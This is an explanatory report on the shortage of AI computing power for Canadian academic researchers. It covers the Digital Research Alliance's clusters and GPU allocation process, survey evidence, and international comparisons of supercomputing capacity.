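# The Digital Research Alliance of Canada and the debate over computing power for Canadian AI research

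## How Canadian researchers get computing power

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada is a federally funded non-profit that coordinates the supercomputers Canada's academic researchers use. The Alliance, the country's three national AI institutes and many university scientists argue that these machines have far too few of the chips AI research runs on. *Can Canada Compute*, a study by The Dais, a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, ranks Canada last in the G7 for publicly available computing power. Sceptics question the comparisons behind that ranking and ask whether academics need machines as large as those of the leading AI companies.

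### Chips, petaflops and clusters

Training an AI model means adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs improve. Almost all the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications do not depend on one another. An ordinary processor (CPU) has at most a few hundred cores, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that work at once. A training run that would take months on a CPU can therefore finish in days on a GPU.

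Memory matters about as much as speed. The H100, the Nvidia chip in most of Canada's newer academic machines, has 80 gigabytes of its own memory. By a common rule of thumb, training takes around 16 bytes for every weight, so a single H100 can train a model with up to roughly five billion weights. A larger model has to be spread over several GPUs, which then spend part of their time passing data to each other. "Compute" is the usual shorthand for chips, memory, storage and networking together.

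Supercomputer builders measure speed in petaflops, or millions of billions of arithmetic operations a second. The GPU section of Fir, the Alliance's largest GPU system, ran at about 20 petaflops on the standard test behind the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest publicly reported supercomputers. It ranked 78th in June 2025 and 105th a year later, according to TOP500's *Simon Fraser University/Digital Research Alliance of Canada*. The figure is only a rough guide to a machine's value for AI, because the test uses the high-precision arithmetic of physics simulations, while AI training can use much less precise numbers, which the same chips process many times faster.

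A university cluster is a room full of servers, called nodes, often with four GPUs each. A fast network connects them, and hundreds of research groups share them. Operators spend much of their effort dividing the machine into smaller parts. On Rorqual, a system in Montréal, they have split half of the H100s into slices as small as an eighth of a chip, as Mashchenko explained in *Migration 2025* (2025), a webinar for users moving to the new systems. In a frontier-scale data centre, the kind leading AI companies use to train their newest models, engineers instead connect tens of thousands of GPUs for one training run. Fir has 640 GPUs, but some public machines are now being planned at frontier scale. The US Department of Energy intends to put 100,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips into Solstice, a supercomputer for scientific research, the business news site The Logic reported.

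### The Alliance and its machines

Canadian academics had shared national computers for about two decades before the Alliance existed, most recently through a federation of regional consortia called Compute Canada. Between 2016 and 2019 the federation installed five new systems, at the University of Victoria, Simon Fraser University, the University of Waterloo, the University of Toronto and McGill University. These systems and their later upgrades cost just under $170 million in federal and provincial capital funding, according to *Current State of Advanced Research Computing in Canada* (Sahrakorpi, Boissonneault and colleagues, 2021). GPU use on the federation's systems had grown about 56 percent a year since 2012, and would have grown faster if more GPUs had been available. Computer scientists, chemists, life scientists, physicists and astronomers together used 87 percent of the GPU time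 in 2019, so AI researchers were competing for GPUs with researchers who simulate molecules and galaxies.

The 2018 federal budget committed $572.5 million to digital research infrastructure. Sahrakorpi and colleagues put the Alliance's share at $375 million up to March 2024. The federal government set up the Alliance in 2019, and the Alliance took over Compute Canada's role in April 2022. *Researcher Needs Assessment* (Pérez-Jvostov, Iron and colleagues, 2021) describes its mandate as coordinating and funding research data management and research software as well as supercomputers.

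The Alliance gets its money through Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that also runs the government's AI compute programs. By its own account, the Alliance has more than 120 member universities, research institutes and hospitals. It supports 26,000 researchers, has over 230 support staff across the country, and has so far invested about $500 million in national systems. Compute Canada's federation had 16,000 registered users in 2020.

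The Alliance coordinates and pays for computing systems that others own. Trillium, the Toronto system, is typical. The federal and Ontario governments fund it, the University of Toronto owns it, and an 18-person team at SciNet, the university's supercomputing centre, runs it, as Scott (2026) reported in *Inside the GTA facility housing one of Canada's most powerful supercomputers*. The building holds nearly $200 million worth of hardware, and its operators do not publicize its address. One group of users simulates the entire ocean there, and another models the interiors of stars.

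During 2025 the host sites replaced four of the five older systems. The Alliance's *National systems* now has the old four marked "end of life" and these five clusters in production:

| System | Host | GPUs | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | Simon Fraser University, Burnaby | 640 H100 | Cedar |
| Rorqual | Calcul Québec, Montréal | 372 H100 | Béluga |
| Nibi | University of Waterloo | 288 H100 | Graham |
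| Trillium | University of Toronto | 252 H100 | Niagara |
| Narval | Calcul Québec, Montréal | 636 A100 (an older chip) | – |

Fir, Nibi, Rorqual, Trillium and Narval have 2,188 GPUs in total, of which 1,552 are H100s. These counts come from the Alliance's *Service Catalogue* for Fir, its *Nibi* page, and the University of Alberta's copies of the Alliance's wiki pages on the other three. The fifth of the older systems, Arbutus in Victoria, still runs, but as a cloud service that mostly hosts virtual machines and data portals.

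### From an account to GPU time

A professor at a Canadian institution first opens a free account and sponsors students and postdocs under it. This is enough for the whole group to run jobs on the national clusters. To run a job, a user writes a short script that specifies the program, the number of GPUs, the memory and the hours, then submits it to the scheduler, software that queues jobs and starts each one when enough hardware is free. Small, short jobs start sooner because they fit into gaps in the schedule. The Fir cluster stops any job after seven days, so longer training runs have to save their progress and return to the queue.

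This default access doesn't guarantee any amount of computing power. Still, the Alliance (2025) found in its usage records that many groups use at least the minimum amount for which it would accept a formal application. They do so by always keeping jobs in the queue and accepting longer waits.

Groups that want more enter the Alliance's annual Resource Allocation Competition. It opens in September and closes in early November, applicants hear in the spring, and awards run from April to the following April. The newest round closed on November 3, 2026, according to *Press Releases* from SHARCNET, the Ontario consortium that runs Nibi. Only faculty members may apply, and each can lead only one research-group application at a time. These applications are limited to ten pages, excluding references. Groups that run a shared service for other scientists, such as a data portal, apply in a separate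 stream and can win awards for up to three years.

Applicants request GPU time in reference GPU units (RGUs), which the Alliance introduced in 2024 to measure different chips on one scale. Under the Alliance's *RAC application guide* for the 2026 round, an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory counts as 4.0 units and a full H100 as 12.2. The smallest permitted request is 25 RGU-years on each cluster, or about two H100s running all year. Groups that need less have to rely on default access. The Alliance raised the minimums in 2024, mainly to cut the number of applications.

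Applications then go through two reviews. Technical staff check that the software will run on the chosen system, that the code uses multiple processors efficiently, and that the amount requested is reasonable. In the Alliance's experience, most applicants overestimate the GPUs they need. Meanwhile, more than a hundred volunteer academics, divided into ten committees by discipline, score the projects. There is no AI committee, so a machine-learning project goes to the committee for computer science and mathematics or the one for the field it applies to. For the 2026 round, the Alliance told these academics to judge how a group would use the computing power and whether it needed that much, but not why the research is important. Scientific excellence had still counted toward the score a year earlier.

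When requests exceed supply, the Alliance scales them down using a formula based on the project's score and, for ordinary processors, the size of the request. For GPUs, it also considers the technical justification and the group's size, research area and record of using GPUs. In the 2025 round, applicants as a whole received 31 percent of the GPU time they requested, compared with 84 percent for ordinary processors. The GPU awards committed 70 percent of the available GPU capacity, leaving the rest for groups on default access.

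A group that wins an award gets a target share of a cluster rather than GPUs of its own. The scheduler compares each group's recent use, measured in reference GPU units (RGUs), with its target share, and moves groups that have used less than their share up the queue. A group with an award still waits for its jobs to start, but not as long as it would without one.

A Dalhousie University team that uses AI to study dairy and poultry farming, for example, won 10 RGU-years on Narval, equivalent to two and a half A100s, for the year from April 2026, along with 558 core-years of ordinary processor time. The rules bar GPU requests below 25 RGU-years, so the team presumably asked for at least two and a half times the GPU time it received. The Alliance valued the package at about $184,000, according to A2I2's *Suresh Neethirajan Awarded National High-Performance Computing Allocation through DRAC*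 (2026). The team pays nothing, and such valuations reflect the cost of providing the service. At the Alliance's 2025 rate, an H100 for a year came to about $14,200, including hardware and support.

### The institutes' own clusters

The national AI institutes have a separate supply. They grew out of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which the federal government launched in 2017 with $125 million over five years. CIFAR, a research organization based in Toronto, led it and works with the three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. A second phase, in 2021, added $443.8 million over ten years, according to ISED. The federal budget of that year earmarked $40 million of the new money for dedicated computing capacity for the institutes' researchers. (The Alliance has a $40 million of its own, from 2025, for the rapid deployment of AI systems. That is a different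 sum, and part of a later round of federal spending.)

The strategy's $40 million went into three clusters, together called the Pan-Canadian AI Compute Environment (PAICE). The Alliance, CIFAR, the institutes and their regional partners set it up in 2023. The Alliance's *Pan-Canadian AI Compute Environment (PAICE)* lists Québec, Alberta and the Vector Institute as funders alongside the federal department ISED.

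All three clusters opened in the spring of 2025. TamIA, which Mila and Calcul Québec manage at Université Laval in Québec City, opened first, on March 31. It began with 88 H100s, based on the node count in the Alliance's *TamIA*. By April 2026 it had 212 H100s and 96 of the newer H200s, according to the University of Alberta's *TamIA*, a later copy of the same page. Vulcan opened on April 15 at the University of Alberta, which runs it with Amii. The Alliance's *Vulcan* lists 1,008 L40S chips. Killarney, which Vector and SciNet manage at the University of Toronto, opened on June 9 with 672 L40S and 80 H100 chips, according to the Alliance's *Killarney*.

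Together, the three machines have 2,068 GPUs, nearly as many as the five national clusters. But about four fifths of them are L40S chips, which are cheaper, have 48 gigabytes of memory and lack a direct high-speed link to other GPUs. A machine full of L40S chips is better suited to many medium-sized experiments than to one large training run. TamIA has the fewest GPUs of the three but is the best equipped for large models.

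These clusters are outside the Resource Allocation Competition and do not appear in the Alliance's *RAC available resources* for 2026. Professors can get access through an institute or by applying to the Alliance for general access. It is a little unclear who qualifies, because Mila's *Pan-Canadian AI Compute Environment Clusters* describes the clusters as reserved for CIFAR AI Chairs, the researchers whose posts the strategy supports, while the Alliance opens them to anyone in Canada who works on AI or applies it. The tier system probably explains the difference, since outsiders can get accounts but share only a small part of each cluster. The top two tiers, which depend on the supervisor's affiliation and the researcher's location, receive 85 percent of each cluster by default, and the third tier receives 10 percent. Mila's researchers are in the top tiers on TamIA and in the third on Killarney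 and Vulcan.

### Other routes

In an open online survey that ISED ran in the summer of 2024, about 40 percent of respondents from the research community named the Alliance as their source of computing power, according to ISED's *What We Heard Report* (2024). It was the most common answer, but many researchers use commercial cloud services, personal computers or their own institutions' systems instead. Few academics rent cloud time by choice, because many grants can't cover it and the public systems are free.

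Researchers may gain two more routes to computing power. In October 2026 the federal government announced that Canada would join the European supercomputer program (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). The government is also holding a competition to build a public AI supercomputer in Canada under the AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (SCIP). According to ISED's *Program guide*, one of the program's two parts is a national service layer, which is meant to support users and connect the new machine to the access and allocation systems that researchers already use.

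## The case that Canadian researchers have too few GPUs

For the year that began in April 2025, research groups asked the Alliance for 43,862 RGU-years of GPU time, about what 3,600 H100s would deliver running continuously for a year. They received 13,673. This gap is the best evidence for people who want more computing power for Canadian academics. They also cite surveys in which researchers complain about queues and scarce GPUs, and they warn that the shortage is causing Canada to lose talent and keeping its scientists from working on large models.

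### Requests and awards

In 2012 applicants asked for only 10 GPU-years (one GPU-year is a single GPU running for a year) and received essentially all of them. Requests reached about 2,800 GPU-years in 2017 and nearly 13,000 in 2020, roughly five times the supply, according to Sahrakorpi and colleagues. They calculated that the unmet requests in 2020 equalled the GPU capacity of eight clusters like Cedar, Fir's predecessor. The chips alone would have cost about $100 million at list price. AI accounted for only part of the demand. Canada's astronomers estimated in December 2020 that by 2025 their field would need 25 times the GPU capacity that all the national systems had at the time.

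Sahrakorpi and colleagues were a working group of Alliance staff, computing managers and professors, writing to inform the Alliance's planning. They had no time to run a survey, so they relied on Compute Canada's records of requests and use.

The new clusters of 2025 changed the supply a great deal. The Alliance published these figures for the rounds before and after:

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
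|---|---|---|
| GPU capacity (RGU-years) | 6,164 | 19,475 |
| GPU time requested | 23,990 | 43,862 |
| GPU time awarded | 5,022 | 13,673 |
| Processor capacity (core-years) | 232,560 | 700,192 |
| Processor time requested | 444,810 | 491,353 |
| Processor time awarded | 189,102 | 416,260 |

GPU capacity tripled, and the share of requested GPU time that the Alliance granted rose from 21 to 31 percent. But requests nearly doubled in the same round, so the unmet part grew from about 19,000 to about 30,000 RGU-years. If the Alliance had given every GPU to applicants, reserving none for default access, it would still have met only 44 percent of their requests. The unmet requests are worth about $35 million a year at the rate the Alliance uses to value its awards. That rate is an average over existing machines, so new ones could cost more or less.

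The 2024 capacity is a little uncertain. The Alliance's *2024 Resource Allocations Competition Results* (2024) put it at 4,237 RGU-years, and by that figure capacity more than quadrupled. The same report described demand as continuing "to outstrip supply". The Alliance's *RAC Annual Reports* lists a report on the 2026 round, so the 2025 numbers are no longer the newest.

### How much the requests exaggerate

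GPU time on the national systems is free, and applicants know that the Alliance will probably cut their requests. Someone who expects to get a third of what they request has a reason to ask for three times what they need. Technical reviewers and the weight the Alliance gives to a group's past use limit this to some extent.

Honest applicants also request more than they need. Sahrakorpi and colleagues pointed out that GPUs were new to many fields, so researchers had little idea how fast their programs would run or how many training runs they would need. Some programs also can't keep a GPU busy. If a job spends half its running time preparing data on an ordinary processor, the GPU it reserved sits idle for that half, and adding more GPUs can at most halve the total time. The Alliance found that most applicants overestimate their needs, and it reported after the 2025 round that they also tend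 to underuse the GPUs they get.

That admission is notable because the Alliance gains from a large shortage. It has an $83.6 million agreement with the federal government, from April 2025 to March 2028, to expand computing capacity for AI research. ISED's *Grants and Contributions* gives the research community's growing demand as a reason for the new capacity. According to its website, the Alliance would also like a single national AI computing facility.

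The 2025 shortage would be an illusion only if applicants needed less than half of what they requested, even if no GPUs were set aside for default access. The Alliance doesn't estimate how much applicants over-request, but its figures for ordinary processors allow a rough check, because processor time is also free of charge. From 2020 to 2024 applicants received only 40 to 54 percent of the processor time they requested, yet requests stayed at around 450,000 core-years. When capacity then tripled, requests rose by only 10 percent. So free time and expected cuts don't by themselves make requests grow out of control. The comparison is imperfect, because people who have run the same simulations for years know their needs better than people who are new to machine learning.

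Some of the gap comes from how the Alliance allocates time. On Trillium, applicants asked for 3,766 RGU-years and got 1,277, although the machine had 2,928. The Alliance applies a scaling formula to requests and leaves room for default access, so a low success rate doesn't always mean that a cluster is full. Scarcity is clearer on Narval, where requests were more than four times capacity and awards slightly exceeded it.

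The people who run the machines also worry about waste. The program for DRI Connect, a May 2026 conference for Canada's research-computing staff, lists a talk by two administrators of Vulcan, the AI cluster in Alberta. In their abstract, they call keeping hardware use high "a persistent challenge", partly because a single GPU can be too large for a job and partly because many researchers find the chips hard to use well. They wrote SoftMIG, software that divides a GPU among several jobs without the long shutdowns that Nvidia's own method requires. In another session, organizers were starting a year-long consultation on what data operators collect and share, because operators regularly have to make decisions without the right data.

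Dividing chips makes room for small jobs. It does little for a group that needs 32 whole GPUs at the same time.

Requests can also understate the need. Groups that want less than the 25 RGU-year minimum can't apply, so their needs don't appear in the totals. In 2021 only about 17 percent of full and associate professors had an account on the national systems. Many of the rest had no use for one, but Sahrakorpi and colleagues suspected that some had given up after a rejected application or a bad experience. Some participants in ISED's 2024 consultation also warned that long waits could lead researchers to change their plans to suit the available machines. If a doctoral student trains a small model because a large one would never get through the queue, the student requests little GPU time and appears in the statistics as nearly satisfied.

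Sahrakorpi and colleagues similarly noted that scientists often set the resolution of their simulations according to the computing time they have been given. When more capacity arrives, researchers quickly use it for new science. Advocates can take this as proof of suppressed demand, but it also means that requests will probably exceed supply however many GPUs Canada buys. The government therefore can't tell from the gap alone how many would be enough. Still, requests would have to be severely exaggerated to account for a gap this large, so a real shortage is very likely, even though 30,000 RGU-years is a poor measure of it.

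### What researchers said when asked

The Alliance ran its first national needs assessment between October 2020 and spring 2021. More than 1,380 researchers answered its survey in February and March 2021, over 350 authors sent in 107 position papers, and 477 people attended online town halls. Pérez-Jvostov and colleagues reported that roughly a third of the respondents, across disciplines, said their computing needs were not being met. Many described long waits and unreliable access to the national systems.

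The published results are limited evidence about GPUs because they cover computing in general. The question on unmet needs drew 969 answers. Researchers in health and in the humanities and social sciences were more likely to ask for money for support staff, which 44 and 46 percent of them, respectively, put among their top five priorities. Scientists and engineers put machines first, and almost half of them chose computers with fast internal networks, which large jobs need. In 2020, Compute Canada asked users about its services as they renewed their accounts, and 85 percent were satisfied or very satisfied, while 3 percent were dissatisfied. These users already had accounts, and those who were satisfied may still have wanted more computing power.

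In the summer of 2023 the Alliance asked researchers which trends would shape their needs up to 2030. Its *Emerging Trends in Research* (2023) lists AI and large-scale computing and storage among the main themes.

ISED's 2024 consultation dealt with AI directly. Between June and September, the department collected more than 1,000 submissions online and by email and held roundtables. In the online survey, 43 percent of respondents from the research community named availability as a barrier, while 25 percent named cost. Among Canadian AI firms and developers, 45 percent named cost. The difference makes sense because companies mostly rent from commercial cloud services, while researchers wait for free machines.

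Researchers reported long waits, especially at busy times of the academic year. They said that the newest GPUs were scarce, that they needed chips with more memory, and that many nodes on the public clusters had only a few GPUs each. Participants also doubted that the upgrades then under way would keep pace with demand. Unmet requests grew in the 2025 round even after the new machines arrived, which lends some support to those doubts.

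The percentages deserve less weight than the complaints. ISED received 942 online responses, of which 20 percent, or about 190, came from researchers or people affiliated with universities and colleges, so 43 percent means around 80 people at most. Respondents could skip questions, the completion rate was 22 percent, and ISED didn't publish the number of answers behind each figure. ISED also asked people for their "most pressing issues" in getting AI compute, which is useful for collecting problems but is a poor way to find out how many people have none. Anyone could take part, and people with a grievance had the most reason to. Ottawa had already announced the money, so the consultation was about how to spend it.

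Advocates also hosted some of the roundtables. The hosts included Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute, as well as CIFAR and the U15, a group of large research universities. ISED summarized what participants said without attributing views to particular institutes, so readers can't tell from its report how far the institutes agreed.

The Alliance then ran the AI Researcher Needs Assessment Survey from September 19 to October 31, 2025. According to Ontario Tech University's *AI Researcher Needs Assessment Survey* (2025), it was meant to help the Alliance better understand what researchers need and to inform recommendations for SCIP, the federal supercomputer program. Searches in early December 2026 found no published results.

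The Alliance invited responses to the survey by emailing university research offices under the heading *Have your say* (2025). Ten days before the deadline, ACENET, the research-computing consortium for Atlantic Canada, sent a reminder, *Tell us your AI needs by 31 October* (2025). A computing specialist at the University of Manitoba forwarded it to users and suggested that lead researchers might want to make their voices heard. Respondents therefore chose to take part, and they knew that their answers could influence a program to buy the machines they were being asked about. Such a survey could show which chips and services AI researchers want, but it would be a poor guide to how many researchers are short of GPUs.

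Self-selection is much less of a problem in a smaller survey by the Canada Foundation for Innovation (CFI), which funds research equipment. In 2025 it asked Canada's 19 national research facilities, such as Ocean Networks Canada, what computing they would need over the next two to five years, and 18 answered. CFI (2026) told a workshop of the facilities that only eight had reported needing GPUs, ranging from 7 to 72 each and averaging 23. That adds up to about 180 GPUs, or 8 percent of the number in the five national clusters. These facilities run instruments and data collections, so the survey is weak evidence about the needs of machine-learning groups. But it does suggest that the pressure for more GPUs comes from a limited part of Canadian science.

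### Talent, large models and dependence on companies

Participants in ISED's consultation said that Canada was losing skilled people to countries with more funding and better access to advanced computers. They reported that candidates for AI jobs and research posts want to know that they will have up-to-date machines, and thought this mattered most for researchers working on large language models. Nancy Ross, vice-principal of research at Queen's University, described a GPU "shortage we have to solve" and argued that Canada can't do its digital research and development without supercomputers, according to Research Money's *Sustainable, sovereign AI requires a national clean electricity grid, more supercomputing power*.

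A researcher who trains large models could plausibly leave for a better-equipped university, but ISED's report doesn't include a count of people who left. Participants in the same discussions also gave other reasons for leaving, including salaries, graduate funding and access to investment capital. ISED noted that Canada had published more AI papers per person than any other G7 country since 2019, although it trailed them all in computing. The report's figures can't settle whether the lack of computing has harmed Canadian research. A sceptic could conclude that good researchers manage without huge machines. Advocates could answer that the papers reflect the work of people hired years earlier, when less research depended on large models, and that the losses will show up later.

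The argument about large models has a firmer technical basis. A node with four H100s has 320 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough to train a model of about 20 billion weights by the rule of thumb of 16 bytes per weight. Training a larger model requires several nodes, and the network between nodes is slower than the links inside one. Such jobs also tend to wait longest in the queue. Researchers therefore complained about memory and the number of GPUs per node as well as the total number of GPUs. The 2025 machines helped by replacing older chips with H100s, but Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022, and researchers who want the latest hardware have fallen behind again.

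None of this shows how many Canadian academics need to train models of that size. Many can study a model that someone else has trained, which takes far less memory than training one. ISED also did not report any argument that safety research in particular requires more GPUs.

Advocates also worry about dependence on companies. In 2021 Pérez-Jvostov and colleagues noted that academics were turning to commercial cloud services, which they took as a possible sign of gaps in the national systems. They wanted private interests kept at arm's length from decisions about public infrastructure. In 2024 some AI companies told ISED that they had become locked in to one cloud provider and faced steep price increases as they grew. Researchers who handle health or defence data were reluctant to put sensitive records on machines run by an outside company. The Alliance wants Canadian research off foreign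 clouds altogether.

A public Canadian machine would solve a real problem for people with sensitive data. Most academics may not feel dependent on companies, however, since free public systems are already their most common source of computing power. In ISED's consultation, most participants did not name data sovereignty or storage location as their main concern about access to computing power.

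## How far behind Canada is, and whether researchers need frontier-scale machines

A March 2024 comparison by the Dais put Canada last in the G7 for computing power, with 41 petaflops to the UK's 82 and the US's 3,726. ISED later repeated the ranking. The Canadian total includes machines that academics can't use, and it comes from a speed test that is a poor measure of AI performance. A count of the GPUs open to academics still puts Canada well behind the UK and Germany. The evidence that Canada is behind is much stronger than the evidence that its academics need machines as large as those of the AI companies.

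### What the Dais counted

The Dais took the November 2023 edition of the TOP500 and added up the scores of all the listed machines in each country. Larger countries tend to have more machines, so it helps to divide the totals by 2023 population:

| Country | Petaflops, November 2023 | Petaflops per million people |
|---|---|---|
| US | 3,726 | 11.1 |
| Italy | 352 | 6.0 |
| Japan | 670 | 5.4 |
| Germany | 256 | 3.1 |
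| France | 173 | 2.5 |
| UK | 82 | 1.2 |
| Canada | 41 | 1.0 |

The UK had twice Canada's total computing power but only about 16 percent more per person. The US had 90 times Canada's total and still had about 11 times as much per person.

The Dais also adjusted for population, but it seems to have swapped the populations of Japan and Germany. With the correct populations, Japan's per-person lead over Canada falls from 7.6-fold to about fivefold, and Germany's rises from 1.9-fold to about threefold. Canada ranks last either way. The error reappears in *Canada’s plans to bridge the AI compute gap*, an April 2024 article by Dais researchers on the OECD's AI website. The article carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own, so the ranking is not an OECD finding.

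The Dais called all this "publicly-available" computing, but universities had less than half of the Canadian total. Their five entries on the list totalled 17.75 petaflops. Four machines belonging to Shared Services Canada, the federal IT agency that hosts the country's weather-forecasting supercomputers, added 20.8, and a private company's machine supplied the remaining 2.66.

Foreign totals have the same flaw. By the Dais's figures, companies owned 31 percent of the US capacity. Leaving out company machines in both countries reduces the US lead per person from about 11-fold to eightfold. Italy's total has since become even less informative about academic research. Eni, an oil and gas company, has two machines there with a combined score of 1,049 petaflops, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). That is slightly more than JUPITER, Europe's fastest public supercomputer.

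Canada also ranked low before the current AI boom. In November 2013 it had the smallest total supercomputing capacity in the G7, with 2.1 petaflops against Italy's 2.7 and the UK's 9.1, although it was ahead of Italy per person (TOP500, 2014). Canadian scientists did some of the founding work in deep learning around that time, but it needed little hardware. In 2012 a University of Toronto team trained AlexNet, the image-recognition model that helped set off the boom, on two gaming GPUs, and few leading AI results today need so little hardware.

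### Changes since 2023

Of the five university entries that the Dais counted, only Narval is still in service. Canada's total has since grown. Four machines installed in 2025 add up to 65 petaflops, but Canadian academics can use only two of them.

The highest-ranked Canadian machine on the November 2025 TOP500 list was private. Telus, a telecommunications company, runs it in Rimouski, Québec, and it came 78th with 22.7 petaflops. Fir, the largest GPU system that Canada's academics share, came 87th. In June 2026, a Harvard University cluster ranked seven places below Fir with nearly the same score, 19.5 petaflops to Fir's 20.0 (TOP500, 2026). So one US university has an AI machine about as fast, on this test, as one that academics across Canada share. That comparison probably matters more than national totals to a researcher choosing between job offers.

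The UK has moved ahead of Canada in computing power per person since 2023, when the two were nearly tied. Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol opened in 2025, scored 216.5 petaflops, more than two and a half times the UK's total in 2023. It alone gives the UK about 3.1 petaflops per million people, while Canada's four new machines, including the private one, provide about 1.6.

The newest list, from November 2026, has the same ten leading machines as June's and only 27 new systems, by far the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). The US had 163 of the 500 systems, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, linked the low turnover to AI data centres, which are absorbing new hardware. Owners decide whether to submit their machines, and the largest AI companies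 mostly don't, so the ranking covers a shrinking share of the world's AI computing.

### Why the scores mislead about AI

The standard TOP500 test, Linpack, uses 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit or even 8-bit ones. How much a machine gains from lower precision depends on its chips. TOP500 also publishes results for a mixed-precision version of the test. A SoftBank machine in Japan with recent Nvidia chips ran 24.4 times faster on that version than on the standard test, while LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the main ranking, ran only 3.6 times faster. LineShine's score is 16 times SoftBank's on the standard test but only 2.4 times on the mixed-precision one. JUPITER, with less than half of LineShine's standard score, practically ties with it on the mixed-precision test.

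The same distortion affects the Canadian entries. In 2025 Shared Services Canada installed a machine with ordinary Intel processors and no listed GPUs. According to TOP500, it scored 12.9 petaflops and ranked 138th that November. Trillium's GPU section scored 9.5 petaflops and TOP500 ranked it 175th, although its 252 H100s make it much better than the other machine for training neural networks.

Vulcan, the AI cluster in Alberta, is an even clearer case. It has more GPUs than any other academic AI cluster in Canada, but it adds nothing to the country's total because its 1,008 L40S chips can manage only about 1.4 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, and a machine needed 2.66 to enter the list in June 2026. In 16-bit arithmetic, the chips' combined peak is above 350 petaflops.

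The Dais ran into this problem when it tried to show what Canada's shortage meant in practice. It estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take 100 days on all the listed Canadian machines together and six months on the university machines alone. It calculated this by dividing the arithmetic needed to train GPT-3, about 3,640 petaflop-days, by the machines' Linpack scores. A petaflop-day is the work a one-petaflop machine does in a day.

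Fir's 640 H100s could train GPT-3 in about two weeks, by a rough estimate that assumes nobody else uses the machine. An H100 can do nearly one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40 percent of that, or 0.4 petaflops per chip. The earlier method, based on Linpack scores, gives 182 days for Fir, 13 times as long.

### The GPUs that academics can use

Counting recent GPUs on academic machines avoids most of these problems. Canada's national and institute clusters have 1,940 GPUs of the H100's generation, including the newer H200s in TamIA. Isambard-AI has 5,448, each packaged with a CPU as an Nvidia GH200. JUPITER has 23,536 GH200s, calculated from its core count in the TOP500 ranking.

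| | H100-generation GPUs | Per million people in the host country | Time to train GPT-3 on the whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 640 | 15 | 14 days |
| All Canadian academic clusters | 1,940 | 47 | (separate machines) |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | 79 | 40 hours |
| JUPITER, Germany | 23,536 | 282 | 9 hours |

The training times assume 0.4 petaflops per GPU throughout. Larger machines usually lose some efficiency, so the last two are optimistic.

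By this count, the UK has about 1.7 times as many recent academic GPUs per person as Canada. Germany and the European supercomputer program each paid for about half of JUPITER, and scientists from across Europe compete for the program's share. Counting only Germany's half gives about 141 GPUs per million people, three times Canada's number. Both gaps would be larger if the count included the other academic machines in the UK and Germany, and smaller if it included Narval's 636 older A100s and Canada's 1,680 L40S chips.

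The comparison with France is closer. Jean Zay, the main AI machine for French academics, had 1,456 H100s after its 2024 upgrade, or about 21 per million people, though France also has a large public machine with AMD chips. Canada's last place in the G7 is therefore less certain for academic AI computing than for total petaflops.

Researchers' access to a machine matters as much as its number of chips. UK researchers apply for free time on Isambard-AI through a government program, the AI Research Resource, which is also open to some companies. JUPITER's operators divide its time among proposals from many sciences, including climate research. Canadians using Fir and Germans using JUPITER both share their machines with physicists and chemists, but the Germans can request a much larger block of GPUs.

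The US National AI Research Resource is harder to compare because it isn't a single machine. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers time on existing federal supercomputers, along with cloud credits and other services that companies donate. Counting every GPU in those systems would greatly overstate how much computing power the program can offer. The US does have more computing power than Canada, but much of it belongs to companies, to universities that bought their own clusters, and to national laboratories that need it for other work, such as simulating nuclear weapons, the main use of El Capitan, the second-fastest machine in the world.

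### How much computing academic work takes

The Dais concluded that Canada's machines were "insufficient for frontier research" and used GPT-3 as its example of a frontier model. Training GPT-3 is now feasible and would take about 25 H100s for a year, or roughly 300 RGU-years, the reference units in which the Alliance awards GPU time. This is about 2 percent of the GPU time the Alliance awarded in 2025 and would be worth about $350,000 at the Alliance's own rates. A group with 64 H100s could finish in five months, but it would be difficult to get that many GPUs at once on a machine shared with hundreds of other groups.

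Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took around 65 times as much computation as training GPT-3. The same training run would take two and a half years on Fir, and almost a month on JUPITER with nobody else using it. In the Alliance's units, that is nearly 20,000 RGU-years, about the entire GPU capacity of the national systems in the 2025 competition. Canada would have to spend far more to let its academics train such models regularly than to catch up with the UK.

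Companies have since built much larger systems. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the capacity of the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2 in the US, at about 946 megawatts. That is roughly 2,000 times the 476 kilowatts that Fir's GPU section drew during its Linpack test, according to TOP500. Even JUPITER, at 15.8 megawatts, drew only about a sixtieth of Colossus 2's capacity. The comparison is inexact because the Colossus 2 figure is a capacity and the others were measured during a test, but no correction for this would change the conclusion. None of the public research machines compared here is frontier-scale today.

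Advocates of large machines have a good argument even if Canada doesn't match the companies' computing power. Some properties of AI models appear only as the models grow, and a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Academics who can't train large models have to rely on the companies' accounts of what happens at that scale. A large public machine could also train one open model for thousands of researchers to study, which would spread the cost widely.

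But studying a large model usually takes far fewer GPUs than training it. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so two H100s can hold it with a little room to spare. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, it fits on one. Researchers can also adapt a model to a new task by training a small set of added weights without changing the original ones. A group with a few GPUs can therefore test a large model's behaviour, look for the internal causes of its errors or adapt it to medical records. Finding out how the model would have turned out if its developers had trained it differently does require training runs, though researchers can often learn a good deal by extrapolating from a series of small ones.

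The dispute therefore depends on how many Canadian academics work on training large models, and nobody has published a good count. The Alliance's 2025 survey of AI researchers might supply one, but its results are not yet public.

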